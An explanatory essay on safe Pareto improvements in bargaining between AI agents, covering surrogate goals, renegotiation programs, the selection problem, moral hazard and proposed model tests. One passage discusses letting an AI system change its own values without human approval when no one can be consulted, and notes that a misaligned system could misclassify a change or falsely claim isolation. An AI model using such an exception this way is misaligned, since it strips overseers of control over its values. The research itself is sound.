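Another example is a surrogate goal. Before anyone threatens an agent, its developer gives it an extra goal that the developer doesn't care about, such as a strong wish that nobody paint a certain desert rock blue. The agent gives in to threats to paint the rock as readily as to threats against its principal's real interests. If painting the rock is slightly easier for the threatener than doing real harm, the threatener will threaten to do that instead.

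Suppose the target would again lose 10 by giving in and 100 if a real threat were carried out. The target gives in 80 per cent of the time, and the threatener then gains the 10 that the target loses. The threatener loses 5 if it carries out the real threat and 4 if it paints the rock.

| | Threatener's expected gain | Target's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Threat of real harm** | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 28 |
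| **Threat to paint the rock** | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 4 = 7.2 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 |

Both sides are better off, although the target gives in just as often as before. The threatener must believe the target really cares about the rock. If it thinks the target will give in only 75 per cent of the time, threatening the rock is worth 6.5 and it goes back to threatening real harm. The target can compensate for this doubt by choosing a surrogate that the threatener loses less by attacking. If the threatener lost only 1 by painting the rock, threatening it would be worth 7.25 even at 75 per cent.

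### A renegotiation program for demands of 50 and 80 per cent

Safe Pareto improvements can also take the form of a renegotiation program. In DiGiovanni's example, agents A and B negotiate over the values of a powerful successor. A's original program demands 50 per cent of the influence over those values, whatever happens. B's original program demands 80 per cent and sets off a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130 per cent, so B's program sets off the device.

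Each agent can wrap its original program in a renegotiation program that works as follows.

1. Check whether the other agent also uses a renegotiation program. If it doesn't, follow the original program.
2. If it does, make the same demand as the original program would have made.
3. If the demands clash, propose a less destructive outcome. Here both agents propose that each should try to take over without using a doomsday device.
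4. If the proposals match, carry them out. Otherwise, follow the original program.

A still demands 50 and B still demands 80, and neither has accepted the other's idea of a fair share. They still end up in conflict, but both survive it. If only one of them uses a renegotiation program, the outcome is the same as before.

If A simply lowered its demand whenever the two demands clashed, and B knew that A would settle for 20 per cent, B would always demand 80. The renegotiation program avoids this because B does not get more by demanding more.

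"Safe" here means safe for the agents that are bargaining. For example, if sellers replaced a price war with something less costly to themselves, that would be a safe Pareto improvement, even though their customers would be worse off.

### Would each agent choose to renegotiate?

Even if an improvement would benefit every agent once all adopt it, each agent may be unwilling to adopt it alone. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) study this problem for agents that submit programs able to read each other's code. They assume that each agent does what is best given its beliefs, but those beliefs can be wrong, so the agents may fail to reach a Nash equilibrium.

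In their example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their principals. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second. Slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. The first assistant can get 1 by accepting slot 2. If it insists on slot 1, it gets 3 if the other gives way and 0 if the other also insists, so it should insist if it thinks the chance of the other giving way is above 1/3. If both assistants think so, both insist and there is no meeting. Renegotiation programs that replace any mismatch with slot 3 would give each principal 1.

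DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player expects to do at least as well if it turns its program into a renegotiation program. If both programs renegotiate to the same outcome, that outcome is at least as good for both players and may be better. Otherwise, both programs act as they would have without renegotiation.

The proof assumes that no player expects to be punished for being willing to renegotiate. An opponent that does not renegotiate must respond to a renegotiation program exactly as it would to the original program inside it. DiGiovanni and colleagues find it implausible that players would punish a program for an option that makes no difference to them. The proof also assumes that players will renegotiate if they expect the same payoff either way.

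### Which improvement?

The agents still have to propose the same improvement, so their original dispute recurs over which one to choose. A might suggest a lottery that gives each side an even chance of control, while B suggests one that gives B an 80 per cent chance. Both lotteries are far better than the doomsday device, but B sets the device off because the proposals don't match. Oesterheld and Conitzer called this the selection problem.

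DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution in which each program announces a set of outcomes it would accept instead of a single one. If the sets overlap, a rule fixed in advance picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. Each set can depend on the other player's program, so a player can offer a modest outcome to a tough opponent without offering it to one that would agree to something better.

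After a failed attempt to arrange the meeting, the first assistant can safely accept any slot, or lottery over slots, that gives the second principal exactly 1 and its own principal at least 1. The second principal would also get 1 by giving way completely and accepting slot 1, so its assistant has no reason to bargain harder to obtain this offer. The second assistant can make the mirror-image offer. The two offers overlap only where each principal gets 1.

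The general theorem guarantees each player at least the payoff of its least favourite efficient outcome. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, puts it more plainly, saying that agents that are transparent enough to each other have individual incentives to avoid catastrophic bargaining failures. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that even repeated renegotiation cannot guarantee more.

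The value of the guarantee varies between games. In the game of Chicken described earlier, each player loses 10 in a crash, while the worst efficient outcome for a player is to swerve alone and lose 1. The guarantee therefore prevents most of the loss. But suppose that two systems are dividing a surplus of 100, either could get all of it, and incompatible demands leave both with nothing. The worst efficient outcome for each system is also to get nothing, so the guarantee doesn't help. It protects agents from conflicts that are worse than surrender, but doesn't ensure that they share the gains from cooperation.

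The theorem also rests on several assumptions, some of which DiGiovanni now wants to relax or replace.

- Programs can read each other exactly and verify how the others would have responded to different programs. Without this, an agent may fear that others will exploit its offer.
- Players choose their programs independently of each other. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument survives without this assumption, but he wants to check it more carefully.
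- Players expect that if they add a modest fallback to the outcomes they accept, the others will not bargain harder.
- Everyone uses the same rule for picking an outcome from the overlap. The players still need to coordinate on this rule, but they have no conflict over it, because each can adjust its set to get the same result from a different rule. It is like agreeing on a programming language.

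The assumption about harder bargaining looks the most vulnerable. One defence is that an agent can offer the fallback only to opponents that don't exploit the offer, so an opponent that bargained harder would lose the fallback. But DiGiovanni acknowledges that the published algorithm lacks this condition and therefore encourages exploitation. He thinks the fix is straightforward, but he hasn't confirmed this formally. An opponent relying on crude information might also bargain harder against every agent willing to renegotiate. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists a related worry from a 2026 post, that willingness to use safe Pareto improvements could affect how aggressive an agent appears to others.

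### Would cheaper conflict invite higher demands?

Even if a renegotiation program never changes a demand, an agent may demand more from the start because it expects conflict to be milder. Insurers face the same problem, known as moral hazard, when insured people take more risks.

Suppose that in the negotiation over the successor, each percentage point of influence is worth 1, using the doomsday device gives each agent −100, and a takeover attempt without it gives each agent 30. An agent knows that its opponent will always accept a demand for 50 but will accept a demand for 80 only 60 per cent of the time. If refusal leads to doomsday, demanding 80 has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 80 − 0.4 × 100, or 8, so the agent demands 50. If refusal leads to the milder conflict, demanding 80 has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30, or 60, so the agent demands 80. Replacing doomsday with the milder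 conflict therefore lowers the opponent's expected payoff from 50 to 24 and the total from 100 to 84.

The improvement is still safe in the technical sense, because it leaves nobody worse off given the demands, but the change in the demand itself hurts the opponent. DiGiovanni expects agents to anticipate this and to take part only if doing so doesn't encourage others to demand more. He considers two ways to make that condition precise.

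Participation independence requires an agent to make the same demand whether or not its opponent takes part, so the opponent does not weaken its own position by joining. Renegotiation programs meet this condition automatically when players choose their programs independently.

Foreknowledge independence is a stricter condition, which requires the agent to demand what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that its opponent would not renegotiate. An agent that demands 80 from everyone, but would have demanded 50 if it had expected no renegotiation, meets only the weaker condition. If it meets an opponent that doesn't renegotiate, there is a 40 per cent chance of doomsday. The conflict is worse because the agent expected it to be safer and so demanded more. That seems a strong reason to want the stricter condition, although DiGiovanni regards the question as open.

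Developers can encourage moderate demands by giving an agent its surrogate goal before it chooses what to demand. The agent then cares about the surrogate and does not want others to attack it, which gives it a reason to be moderate. A developer who fixes the demands first has less reason to be moderate, knowing that attacks on the surrogate will not hurt the developer.

### Commitments that close the option

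Some sensible precautions could accidentally rule out these methods. DiGiovanni imagines developers who try to prevent misalignment by forbidding their AI system from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems killed everyone who could give approval, a surviving system could never adopt a surrogate goal, even if that would prevent further destruction. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult anyone, and thinks it would add very little risk of misalignment.

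That exception may be riskier than it looks, because a misaligned system might misclassify a change it wants as a surrogate goal or wrongly conclude that it can't reach anyone. It would be safer for developers to approve specific surrogate goals in advance, while people can still examine them.

An agent could also remove the option by committing to a fixed demand before considering any alternative. Preventing this requires much less agreement than choosing a welfare function, because each developer can train its own agents to look for alternatives before committing irreversibly. But the incentive to commit first would remain, so a developer might hesitate to train its agents this way unless its rivals did too.

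### Will capable agents find these methods themselves?

If DiGiovanni is right that advanced systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default, the case for acting in advance rests on the remaining chance that they won't. He doubts that general progress in AI will necessarily bring careful reasoning about unfamiliar ways of bargaining. He reports that current models help with some tasks but are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material. He calls this evidence anecdotal, and models may improve quickly.

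The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to build tests that would replace these impressions with data. The tests would check whether models recommend commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements, misunderstand the concept when given the definition, or make high-stakes decisions without looking for alternatives. They would begin with simple chats and move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents. The researchers would also test whether explanatory material alone improves the models' behaviour. DiGiovanni accepts that clear failures may appear in only a small share of cases, and that results from current systems may not apply to later ones.

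Researchers could usefully extend this work by giving models the tools to write conditional programs without mentioning renegotiation, then recording whether the models invent a milder fallback and whether they do so before or after locking in their demands. If successive models did this more reliably, developers could leave most of the problem to their agents. If better models instead got better at committing first, that would support Torges's argument.

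Testing his claim that developers are better placed to coordinate requires a different experiment. Pairs of people could prepare AI agents to bargain for real money. Some pairs would agree on rules before learning whose agent had the stronger position, some would agree afterwards, and others would leave everything to the agents. If early agreement prevented more clashes than the agents prevented by themselves, it would be worthwhile, at least in situations the rules covered.

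Researchers could test the moral hazard objection by making a milder fallback available in a random half of negotiations and comparing the demands. The fallback could still reduce the total loss even if demands rose. In the doomsday example, a clash with the device leaves the two agents with 300 less in total than a settlement would, while the milder conflict leaves them with 40 less. The fallback would therefore increase the total loss only if clashes became more than 7.5 times as common, rising from 4 per cent of negotiations to over 30 per cent, for example. The experiment should also include opponents that refuse to renegotiate, because higher demands would do the most damage against them.
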